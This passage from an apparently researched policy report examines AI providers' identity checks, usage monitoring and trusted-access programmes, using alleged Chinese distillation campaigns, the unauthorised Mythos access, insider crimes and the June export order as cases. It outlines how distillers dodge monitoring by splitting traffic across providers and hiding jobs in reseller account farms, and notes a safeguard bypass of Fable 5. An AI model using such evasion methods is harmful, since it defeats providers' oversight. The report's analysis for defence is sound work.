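Chinese officials rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press). Embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the claims a deliberate attack on Chinese AI, according to The Next Web. The Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet.

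None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) adds that the foreign ministry disputed neither the claims about particular companies nor the account of how requests travelled. The companies' silence is not an admission, and they may have good legal reasons for it, but it leaves the American version as the only detailed one.

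The Commerce Ministry's legal point has some merit. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and their complaint rests on unauthorised access, the scale of the extraction and breaches of the providers' terms. Just Security's article, which favours punishing the laboratories, concedes that whether a model's answers count as trade secrets is a new question, and that outsiders can't easily measure how much a laboratory gains from distillation. The agencies accuse the Chinese government of knowing about the extraction, not of directing it, and SecureWorld notes that they present even that as an inference.

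### Would an identity check have stopped these campaigns?

The table lists the best-described cases from these accounts. In the last column, an identity check means requiring a physical document and a live selfie for every account, and allowing one account per person. The entries in that column are judgements that neither the companies nor the agencies have tested.

| Who | How detected, or signs reported | How long active | Would an identity check probably have stopped it? |
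|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, using Claude | Synchronised traffic, shared payments, metadata | From late 2024, according to the agencies | No. At the campaigns' average use per account, it needed only about 225 accounts |
| Moonshot, using Claude | Metadata that matched senior staff | From mid-2025, allegedly into 2026 | No. It could recruit a few hundred people |
| MiniMax, using Claude | Metadata, infrastructure and timing | Late 2025, according to the agencies; still running when found | No, but it might have become much smaller |
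| Unnamed reseller with over 20,000 accounts | Anthropic does not say | Anthropic gives no dates | Perhaps. It would have needed 20,000 people |
| StepFun, using Claude and GPT | Pools of employee accounts that shared the load | Late 2025 to early 2026 | No. Employees have their own documents |
| DeepSeek, using OpenAI's models | Large data transfers, hidden routing | Seen in 2024, reported to Congress in 2026 | Probably not, if it sent requests through another company's account |

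Providers publish only the cases they catch, and they choose which of those to publicise, so the table can't show what share of distillation they find. All six cases involve distillation, which is the easiest misuse for monitoring to detect because it needs enormous traffic. None involves a lone actor asking a few dangerous questions, and success at finding large campaigns is no reason to expect success at finding small ones.

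### Where monitoring falls short

Signals that work within one company fail when a campaign is split across several. The agencies say the laboratories deliberately spread requests over several providers and platforms, so each provider saw only part of the pattern. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. SecureWorld points out that competitors have no established mechanism for a broader exchange, and that the agencies do not say who should convene one or how the law would protect participants.

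Mixing customers in one account has a similar effect. Suppose a reseller spreads a distillation job of a million requests across 20,000 accounts, so that each handles 50. If each account also handles about 600 ordinary requests from students and programmers, fewer than one in 12 of its requests belong to the job. A provider that looks at one account alone sees what looks like a busy programmer asking a few repetitive questions.

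A provider that finds the network can close all of it for unauthorised resale, but this will also cut off the students, who will probably look for another reseller.

Dual-use work is harder to judge because the same request can be honest or not. CyberScoop notes that companies and open-source groups often distil models in legitimate work. SecureWorld expects providers to have trouble telling a distillation campaign from a large business customer or researchers testing the model's abilities. A university measuring how well Claude reasons might send thousands of similar questions and ask for complete reasoning every time. It differs from a laboratory building a rival model mostly in who it is and how it uses the answers, and the provider cannot see that use.

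Links between accounts can mislead in the same way. Employees of one company share a payment card, an office network and working hours, and may all use the same template. They look like a small account farm, especially if each has a personal subscription that the employer reimburses.

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider doesn't keep their requests after answering them. The provider can still check each request automatically as it arrives, and it may keep billing and volume records. But it can't search past requests when a new warning sign emerges, and reviewers can't read them. This gives the provider good reason to vet these customers more carefully before agreeing to such terms.

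The law may also restrict monitoring. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), an academic survey of controls on the use of AI models, notes that monitoring each request intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a model's training does, and that the law in this area lags behind the technology.

Ansari rated 20 such controls and found that 15 already have a working commercial basis, but they are ready only against users of low to medium capability and companies that cooperate in running the service. None was adequate against a highly capable, state-level operator of such a service. These are one researcher's ratings, and a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The limits are still useful to know because a reseller is an uncooperative middleman between the provider and the user, and the six Chinese companies have much more money and skill than an ordinary misuser.

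False positives are the least documented weakness of usage monitoring. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for its distillation classifiers, the software that separates suspicious requests from ordinary ones. A detector of hijacked AI agents wrongly flagged 39 percent of the harmless runs most like attacks, which gives some idea of how often monitoring might flag legitimate dual-use work.

Distillation accounts are more common than terrorists' accounts, so equally accurate monitoring produces a larger share of correct flags. Suppose 24,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts are fraudulent. A classifier that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces 21,600 correct flags and about 99,800 false positives, so roughly one flag in six is correct. With 100 serious misusers among 10 million customers, the same accuracy gave one in 1,100.

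Checking whether a flagged account is linked to another flagged account makes the flags more accurate still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of the correctly flagged accounts share a payment method with another flagged account, and only 2 percent of the wrongly flagged ones do. About 17,300 fraudulent accounts and 2,000 honest ones then remain, so about nine flags in ten are correct. Workplaces where everyone uses the same card would raise the 2 percent figure. The example shows why links are worth so much of a provider's effort, and why a misuser with a single account escapes the most effective check.

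### What identity adds to monitoring

Just Security's article reports that resellers replaced the accounts Anthropic banned within hours. An identity check can make a ban last longer, because the provider bans a person instead of an email address. For the network with 20,000 accounts, phone verifications would have cost about $5,200 at the average US price of 26 cents. Using a different volunteer for each account, at $30 each, would have cost $600,000, and the reseller would have had to find 20,000 people, then another 20,000 after a mass ban.

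A well-funded laboratory could pay that, so the effect would fall mainly on resellers that depend on low prices. The approach also requires the provider to check every account, while Anthropic checks only some. A reseller can test which of its accounts escape the check and concentrate its traffic on those.

Identity records can also help link accounts. If two companies give the same registration number, or the same person verifies both, a provider can connect them even if their traffic looks unrelated. Recruited strangers each have a separate document, so the provider has to link them through payments, timing and servers, as Anthropic did with DeepSeek. Another difficulty, according to Ansari, is that vetting was developed for large customers with long computing jobs, whereas API customers send huge numbers of small requests through software.

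A verified name is most useful to investigators when the customer is the real user and lives where the police can reach them. Neither condition held for the distillation campaigns. The identity document behind a recruited account would have led to the recruit, while the metadata led to DeepSeek's researchers and Moonshot's managers. Even the right names had limited use, because criminal charges against people in China would probably be difficult to enforce, according to Just Security's article. The article recommends putting the laboratories on the Entity List and, if that fails, freezing their assets. But it also cites Kharon, a risk intelligence company, which documented listed Chinese technology firms setting up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

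Knowing the customer can also prevent false positives. A provider that has confirmed a firm's size and business has an innocent explanation for heavy traffic, and it can phone someone there to ask about a sudden increase. The agencies advise a provider that alters its answers to inform genuine researchers, which it can do only if it knows who they are. It can't identify them through monitoring alone, because a distiller can easily ask the kinds of questions a researcher would.

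When a barred company uses a model for ordinary work, little besides its identity distinguishes it from a permitted customer. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary work on its own software as well as for distillation. Nothing in a request to fix a bug shows that it comes from a company Anthropic has barred. The provider can look for indirect signs, such as a time zone or a network address, or it can ask who the customer works for and try to check the answer.

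## Misuse by people who pass the checks

Some customers need help that looks like misuse. A security tester has to break into a client's network to find its weak points, and a vaccine researcher has to study the virus. OpenAI and Anthropic check who such customers are and, if satisfied, relax some of their models' safeguards. Approving a misuser is therefore more dangerous than giving them an ordinary account, because they get a more useful tool than the public has.

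### What approved customers get

OpenAI says it now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels.

| Level | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, but not the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to a specialised hacking model |
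| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysis of malicious software, response to attacks, checks on whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the writing of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Claude Fable 5.2, which the public can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted customers can use, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work, so vetting determines who may use the model without some of them.

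Individuals who want Defense Access go through Anthropic's usual identity check and describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI asks individuals for a government ID and a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October 2026 they have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the account holder is signing in. The key makes an approved account much harder to steal, but it does not stop an approved person from misusing their own access.

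Organisations that want Red Team Access must provide more evidence. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and either a sample of recent work or a client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. GAO's sham buyers of radioactive material would probably have failed these checks, but a capable criminal might pass, because a credit for finding a flaw shows skill without showing honesty.

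Anthropic leaves much of the vetting of individual staff to their employers. An organisation that wants either of the two higher levels must attest that it runs background checks, provides the devices its testers use and controls their outgoing connections, but an attestation is only the customer's word. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access.

Both companies keep monitoring approved customers. Anthropic normally stores their data, for 30 days with Mythos models, and requires that people be able to review what its software flags. But customers who already have an exemption from data storage can keep it, so some organisations with the most dangerous capabilities may also leave the fewest records. Anthropic also bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place after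 approval, and refusals are not reduced until a user or administrator turns that setting on. It forbids customers to resell access or pass it to outsiders. A purchase or contract does not guarantee approval, which gives reviewers some protection from the kind of pressure that insiders allegedly put on Super Micro's compliance staff.

The checks can also fail because the provider makes an error. OpenAI corrected a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Its help page does not include the number of accounts or an explanation of the fault.

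Anthropic offered the first Mythos model to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and later invited about 150 more. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that no AI developer it knew of had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to prevent misuse of such a model's hacking skills. Individuals can now apply too. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Pressure to be fair to defenders will tend to widen access, and each expansion adds people who might misuse the models.

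### The group that used Mythos Preview from launch day

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and had written working attacks on them. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group got in through that connection and some informed guesswork.

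Bloomberg's reporters relied on an unnamed source and documents. The group also gave them screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Its members used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They told reporters they were curious.

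Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or spread beyond that environment. It does not appear to have published the outcome of the investigation.

Anthropic had picked its partner organisations carefully, but the group got in through a supplier, which customer vetting would not have covered. Unauthorised people could also get in through an approved customer. When a provider approves an organisation, the approval in practice extends to every employee, contractor and guest who can sign in, anyone they share their access with, and anyone who steals a key.

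David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that 2,000 people have access and that each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of abusing it, lending it or losing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

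1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

If each approved user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing access, a team of 75, the most that Anthropic allows for Red Team Access, has about a 7 percent chance of including at least one person who does. Across 27 such teams, with about 2,000 members in total, the chance rises to about 87 percent. Capping team size makes a leak easier to trace, since only 75 people could be responsible, but the total risk still grows with every team the provider approves.

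The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gave the model only harmless tasks. If so, monitoring for dangerous requests would have found little. An unfamiliar device or location would have been a better sign. The group had been using Mythos for two weeks when Bloomberg published its report, and according to Quiroz-Gutierrez it still had access then. Anthropic hasn't said whether it had noticed. Its current rules for Red Team Access require company accounts and company-controlled devices, which would make this kind of entry harder wherever the customer enforces them.

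### Security professionals who attacked companies

The Mythos group needed someone else's approved access. People with their own access are a harder problem for vetting, as a recent American prosecution illustrates. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* covers Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin, who with Angelo Martino attacked companies across the United States in 2023. They used BlackCat ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment.

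All three had jobs helping ransomware victims. Goldberg managed the response to attacks at the security company Sygnia, and Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs at DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. Martino was also a negotiator at DigitalMint. One victim paid about $1.2 million in Bitcoin, and the men split their share three ways and laundered it, according to the Justice Department. Martino also profited from his position by giving the BlackCat gang confidential information that helped it obtain the largest possible ransoms, the Justice Department announced when he pleaded guilty.

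Goldberg and Martin received four years each in spring 2026. Martino received 70 months, according to it-daily's *Insider Aided Ransomware Gang*.

None of these accounts connects the crimes with AI, and the attacks came before the AI companies' programmes. But on paper the men would have been excellent applicants, with genuine documents, real employers and a professional reason to handle ransomware every day. Anthropic lists Goldberg's speciality among the uses for Defense Access. If he asked how a piece of ransomware works, the request would look the same whether he wanted to help a client or attack a stranger.

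Monitoring might have done better once the men chose a target that had not hired them. To catch this, a provider would need to know which networks a customer may test. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but its application page does not ask for a list of those systems. With a list, its software could check whether the target of a request is permitted. Testers would find providing one a nuisance, and clients might object to being named to an AI company, so requiring a list would make most sense for the two higher levels.

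The case also weakens the hope that fear of being traced restrains professionals. The three men attacked companies even though they had careers, used their own names at work and lived where American police could arrest them. People deterred by this fear leave no court records, so the case shows that the deterrent can fail but not how often.

### The anthrax letters

Trusting the wrong person could be far worse in biology. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

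The FBI and the Justice Department closed the anthrax letters case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had spent much of his career on anthrax vaccines. He was responsible for a flask of spores that the FBI identified as the source of the anthrax in the letters, and he had worked unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were posted. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

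The scientific evidence is weaker than the FBI's conclusion suggests. A National Academies committee reviewed it at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The spores in the letters shared genetic features with those in the flask, which is consistent with the FBI's account, but the committee thought investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising separately in another batch. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, not only the laboratory work.

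If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, he was vetted about as thoroughly as any scientist could be, and his ordinary work gave him both the material and an innocent reason to handle it. But a panel of behavioural experts later concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The Army could have obtained that history but did not use it, much as BIS never entered some failed end-use checks on its watch list.

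If the FBI was wrong, the case shows how suspicion can fall on an innocent person. Investigators had earlier pursued Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at the same laboratory. The government later cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million. When everyone with access is qualified and vetted, their credentials are of little help in telling the guilty from the innocent.

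### How well a clean record predicts good conduct

Anthropic relies on employers' background checks for its higher levels of access, and those checks mainly search for criminal records. Criminal records do little to predict who will abuse a position of trust.

In 2005, researchers from the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged an organisation's computer systems. About 30 percent of the insiders had an arrest on record, which did little to distinguish them from the general public. According to a national survey that criminologists analysed in 2012, about 30 percent of Americans have been arrested by the age of 23, excluding minor traffic offences.

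Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted-access programme and 10 of them would misuse it. If 30 percent of both the misusers and the honest applicants had an arrest record, refusing everyone with a record would turn away 3 misusers and about 3,000 honest applicants. Of the 7,000 people admitted, 7 would be misusers, so the share of misusers would still be one in 1,000.

The two figures cover different age groups and periods, so the comparison is rough. Employers may also have turned away some applicants with records, in which case the study would miss saboteurs whom background checks had already kept out. The same caution applies to surveys by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. They regularly find that well over 80 percent of people who defraud their employers have no earlier fraud charge or conviction, so a check for past fraud would have missed them.

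A criminal record can be a poor guide even to ordinary performance. Lundquist, Pager and Strader studied 1.3 million people who joined the US military, which admits some applicants with serious criminal records after an individual review. Recruits with felony records left early at the same rate as other recruits and were promoted faster. The review probably selected the most promising applicants with records, which is evidence that individual review works better than a rule about records.

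Recent offences are better than old ones at predicting whether someone will offend again. Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway found that after six or seven years without a new offence, a person with a record came close to having the same risk of offending as a person with no record. A provider that wants to use records should therefore look at recent and relevant convictions, such as for hacking or fraud, and should not expect to catch many people that way. Goldberg, Martin and Martino would be easy to exclude only after their convictions.

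### Differential access for defenders

Both companies' programmes resemble differential access, a strategy researchers proposed in 2025 to give defenders an advantage over attackers by controlling who gets AI with hacking skills. A developer first estimates how dangerous the model's skills are and decides what it wants defenders to achieve with them, such as safer open-source software. It then rates possible users on how securely they could handle the model and how much others depend on them.

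The ratings and the danger together determine how open access should be. Everyone can use a low-risk model, and defenders are especially encouraged to do so. For riskier skills, the developer checks identities and controls what each user can do. Access to the most dangerous skills is limited to a few users, who are rigorously vetted and continuously monitored. The proposal's supporters worry about giving attackers access, but also about denying it to defenders. Defenders who follow the rules would have to work without a strong model, while attackers may steal one, build one or download one that is only slightly weaker.

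This is a sensible way to choose organisations, but the two insider cases began with individuals. A company that helps ransomware victims, like those the BlackCat attackers worked for, would score well on both ratings because it has skilled staff and many clients who depend on it. A rating of Anthropic's partners would not have covered its contractor. In both cases, protection would have had to come from the controls the proposal adds after admission, such as limits on what each user can do and a log of what they did.

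One version of the proposal goes further and keeps the model away from customers. A trusted operator, perhaps a government, uses it to test other organisations' defences and gives them the results. Anthropic already accepts applications for a commercial equivalent, in which a security firm's staff use Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Far fewer people would have access they could leak, which would help prevent a repeat of the Mythos case. The arrangement would help less against someone like Martino, who worked for an intermediary that clients trusted. The operator would also know the weak points of every organisation it had tested.

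### Institutions that vouch for scientists

In biology, the provider has an additional difficulty, which is that software often can't tell whether a new design is dangerous. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, therefore propose that providers of AI tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules pay more attention to the user. Their scheme has three tiers:

1. A research institution confirms who the scientist is, approves the purpose and vouches for both. The provider decides which institutions to trust, asks more of them when a tool is more dangerous, and refuses anyone on official exclusion lists.
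2. Software compares each design with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a design looks dangerous and the declared purpose does not explain it, the provider can hold it back until a person has reviewed it.
3. The provider looks for patterns over time, such as repeated warnings or work that doesn't fit the purpose. A person, not software, decides whether to suspend the user.

Feldman and colleagues give the example of a scientist who generates sequences similar to influenza proteins. If the scientist has declared work on an influenza vaccine, a reviewer lets the work continue. If the declared subject is the DNA of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, the mismatch leads to a closer review. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble can lose access for everyone there. Providers would also share lists of banned users so that those users could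 not move to a competitor.

The scheme looks strong against impostors. It would have required the pseudonymous buyer in the gene-synthesis test to get a recognised institution to vouch for a real person, and a provider that asked for that confirmation would have had a good chance of stopping the order.

The tiered checks would have been much weaker against Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. The Army's laboratory would have vouched for him as one of its experts. Anthrax-like designs would have matched his declared work on vaccines, just as the influenza sequences match the vaccine developer's. Only the third tier might have caught him, because the FBI did find a change in his night-time hours. Investigators recognised its importance after the attacks, when they knew which weeks to examine. A reviewer who saw it beforehand would have had to distinguish it from other scientists'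 late nights.

Vouching also moves the problem the Mythos case exposed, because institutions could sponsor visiting scholars, collaborators and independent researchers, who are less closely supervised than permanent staff. The threat of losing access for everyone gives a university a reason to choose them carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet about a problem it discovers, unless providers treat early reports more leniently than concealment.

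Feldman and colleagues base their tiers on anti-money-laundering rules. The second and third tiers depend partly on comparing users' behaviour with their declared purpose, much like the fixed profiles that bank compliance officers rated poorly. A scientist's declared project is narrower than a bank customer's spending, so a mismatch may be stronger evidence of misuse. But research also changes direction for good reasons, and a provider that made it hard for users to update their purpose would mostly flag researchers whose findings had led them to new questions.

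Nobody appears to have measured either scheme's effect on misuse. A trial that counted attacks would be unlikely to show whether the checks work, because serious misuse is so rare that a programme with a few thousand members might see none for years either way. A provider could get an answer sooner by recruiting testers who are qualified professionals with genuine employers, unlike GAO's investigators, who had to invent a company. It could give some of them a harmless task that breaks the rules of their approval and count how many of these violations its reviewers and monitors notice.

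## Legitimate users shut out by identity checks

Vetting also shuts out customers who would never have misused a model. The largest case so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone.

### The order to exclude foreigners

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Like their later versions, they were one model with different safeguards: the public got Fable 5, and selected partners working on cyber defence got the less restricted Mythos 5. According to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any other country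 or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The order therefore covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, so the order mostly affected people who were not under suspicion.

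Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and it took effect immediately. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans who could lawfully have kept using them. Older Claude models stayed available. Anthropic complied, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow flaw.

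### What a narrower ban would have required

To comply more narrowly, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship or immigration status of everyone whose requests reached the two models. It had been checking some users' identities since April, but even a completed check might not have established their status. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship. A passport isn't always enough either, because US export rules don't treat permanent residents or recognised refugees as foreign persons. A French engineer with a green card could lawfully have used Fable 5, but a French colleague on a temporary visa could not.

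Business customers are harder still. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that employees, contractors and affiliates may also reach a model indirectly, through internal tools, API calls or automated agents. The provider would need different information for each route:

| How a request reaches the model | Whose status matters | Who might know it |
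|---|---|---|
| Personal subscription | The subscriber, and anyone who shares the login | The subscriber |
| Company plan | Each employee and contractor with a login | The employer |
| Another company's product, through the API | Each of that company's own customers | Often nobody |
| Automated agent | Whoever gives the agent its tasks | The company that runs the agent |

A provider could ask business customers to certify that only permitted people use the model, but it would then be relying on their word.

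On 26 June, Lutnick avoided the question of who was foreign by exempting a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. It covered about 100 US organisations (Capacity, *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance on Anthropic*, 2026), while about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Anthropic had picked those 200 firms itself, and all of them went at least two weeks without a tool they used to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting when the government withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

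Anthropic addressed the problem that prompted the order without screening by nationality. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The company found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in getting the order lifted, but if its tests were sound, a foreign intelligence service lost little when it lost access to Fable 5. The episode can't show whether screening by nationality would keep such a service out, because Anthropic never screened anyone. A service could also recruit an American to open the account.

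### Accounts closed after a passport check

In the autumn, some Russian citizens complained that they had lost their Claude accounts immediately after uploading a passport for Anthropic's identity check. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected their posts. One lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa and had paid for a subscription two days earlier. Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. One user said that their appeal had failed and that they could only export their old chats.

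Anthropic's published rules exclude people in unsupported regions and companies based or controlled there, but don't mention citizenship. They also exclude those companies' employees abroad, as Meduza points out. A Russian in Georgia may therefore use Claude if employed by a Georgian firm, but not if working remotely for a Moscow firm, and the passport looks the same in both cases.

The company has confirmed little beyond its written rules and the fact that it checks some users' documents. It had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them, and the accounts of instant bans come only from users' posts. Tech Times UK found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans. Some holders of Chinese passports kept their accounts, which counts against a blanket ban on citizens of unsupported countries.

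One user in Georgia published an unauthenticated message from Anthropic's security team. According to the message, automated systems had detected many signs of rule-breaking on the account, and staff had reviewed them. If the message is genuine, Anthropic may have suspected the account before it received the passport, which would fit its explanation in June that it asks for ID from users it has flagged but not banned. Another possibility is that Anthropic treats a Russian passport as a sign that the user is in Russia unless a residence permit contradicts it. Meduza reports bans on people who lived outside Russia but had no residence permit elsewhere, which supports the second possibility. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing, for each issuing country, how many people it checked and how many then lost their accounts.

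Anthropic's help page now gives banned users less information about the possible reasons for a ban. In April, it listed four reasons for a ban after verification, including an account created from an unsupported location and use by someone under 18. The current version mentions only repeated violations of Anthropic's policy or terms, as examples of "a variety of reasons". Some users also had practical trouble with the checks. EconoTimes reports that people asked for a second ID could not change the type of document they had selected, and that support pages kept redirecting them.

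### Missing papers, refusals and leaks

Some honest customers can't produce an acceptable document. Anthropic rejects temporary paper IDs, damaged documents, digital IDs and, in the newer version of its help page, expired ones. In 2023 the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, though most of them probably don't use Claude. The problem is smaller in rich countries, but a University of Maryland survey found that about 1 percent of adult US citizens, or 2.6 million people, had no government photo ID.

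Other users have identity documents but refuse to submit them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the number of people who abandon a check, so the only evidence is anecdotal. In a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a US citizen refused to upload anything more just to use a company's models. Another commenter asked why people who already give their name to pay, and confide in the model daily, would object to a five-minute check. The reply was that the check would give a third party everything it needed to steal their identity. Customers can cancel a payment card, but as the Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks* points out, they cannot reset their face.

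For journalists and dissidents, the danger is a record that connects their name to their questions. A reporter in exile might ask for help with leaked documents or a government's surveillance software, and those requests could look suspicious enough to prompt an identity check. Anthropic promises not to share identity data outside its fraud-prevention partners except in response to valid legal requests. No company can refuse such requests, so a dissident's safety depends partly on which governments can make them. In 2015 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, advised governments not to make identification a condition of using online services. A journalist who wants to stay anonymous can run a downloadable model on a private computer, but it will usually be weaker than the hosted ones.

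Stored documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer-support contractor and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Those users had sent their IDs to contest decisions about their age. Anthropic's checks work similarly if, as its spokesperson said in June, they let flagged users appeal. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the leak could have been thousands of times larger if the company had required an ID from everyone and kept the copies in the same place.

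Persona stores the images, so Anthropic has no copies to lose, but Persona holds documents for many clients' users, which makes it a more attractive target. An Anthropic spokesperson did not say when the company has the images deleted, while the games company Roblox, another Persona client, says it deletes them immediately after processing, according to the Miami Herald. Once the images are deleted, however, the police can no longer obtain them. A provider could delete the images and keep only the name and document number, which would serve investigators nearly as well and be less useful to a thief.

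### The case for selective checks

Anthropic's main defence is that few honest users face a check, though the company has not published a count. Checking only flagged customers does reduce the number of honest people who fail. In the earlier example of 10 million customers, if the provider asked everyone for ID, more than a million honest people would fail on the first try. If it asked only the roughly 100,000 customers its software had flagged, about 10,500 honest people would fail, and the provider would collect 1 percent as many documents.

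Users who lose an account can appeal, and Anthropic publishes the results. In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. Users appealed about 3.5 percent of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 percent to 11 percent. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. The figures cover bans for every reason, and the company doesn't say how many followed an ID check. If 11 percent of all bans had been mistaken, there would have been 1.2 million wrongful bans. That is almost certainly too high, because resellers and spammers have little reason to appeal, but the true number is probably well above 42,000.

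Without vetting, a company or a government may decide that nobody should have a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved, and planned a wider release in the following weeks. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, at least Americans could have kept access to Fable 5.

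Everyone else might have been worse off, though, because a government can more easily order a ban that a company can enforce, and a ban that spares its own citizens will meet less resistance at home. The June order inconvenienced Americans, and some fought it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and whether other models had the same capability. They were concerned partly about the effect inside the United States. Mayer Brown calls it novel for the government to treat access to a model as an export, and warns that the same reasoning could extend to many other cloud products.

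Providers can also reduce the harm to users who fail a check. During the June shutdown, customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI lets organisations that fail its check keep their existing access. The people who complained in the autumn said they had lost their accounts altogether. A provider that is unsure about someone's documents could let them use an older model while it decides the appeal.

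### Proving one fact without showing a passport

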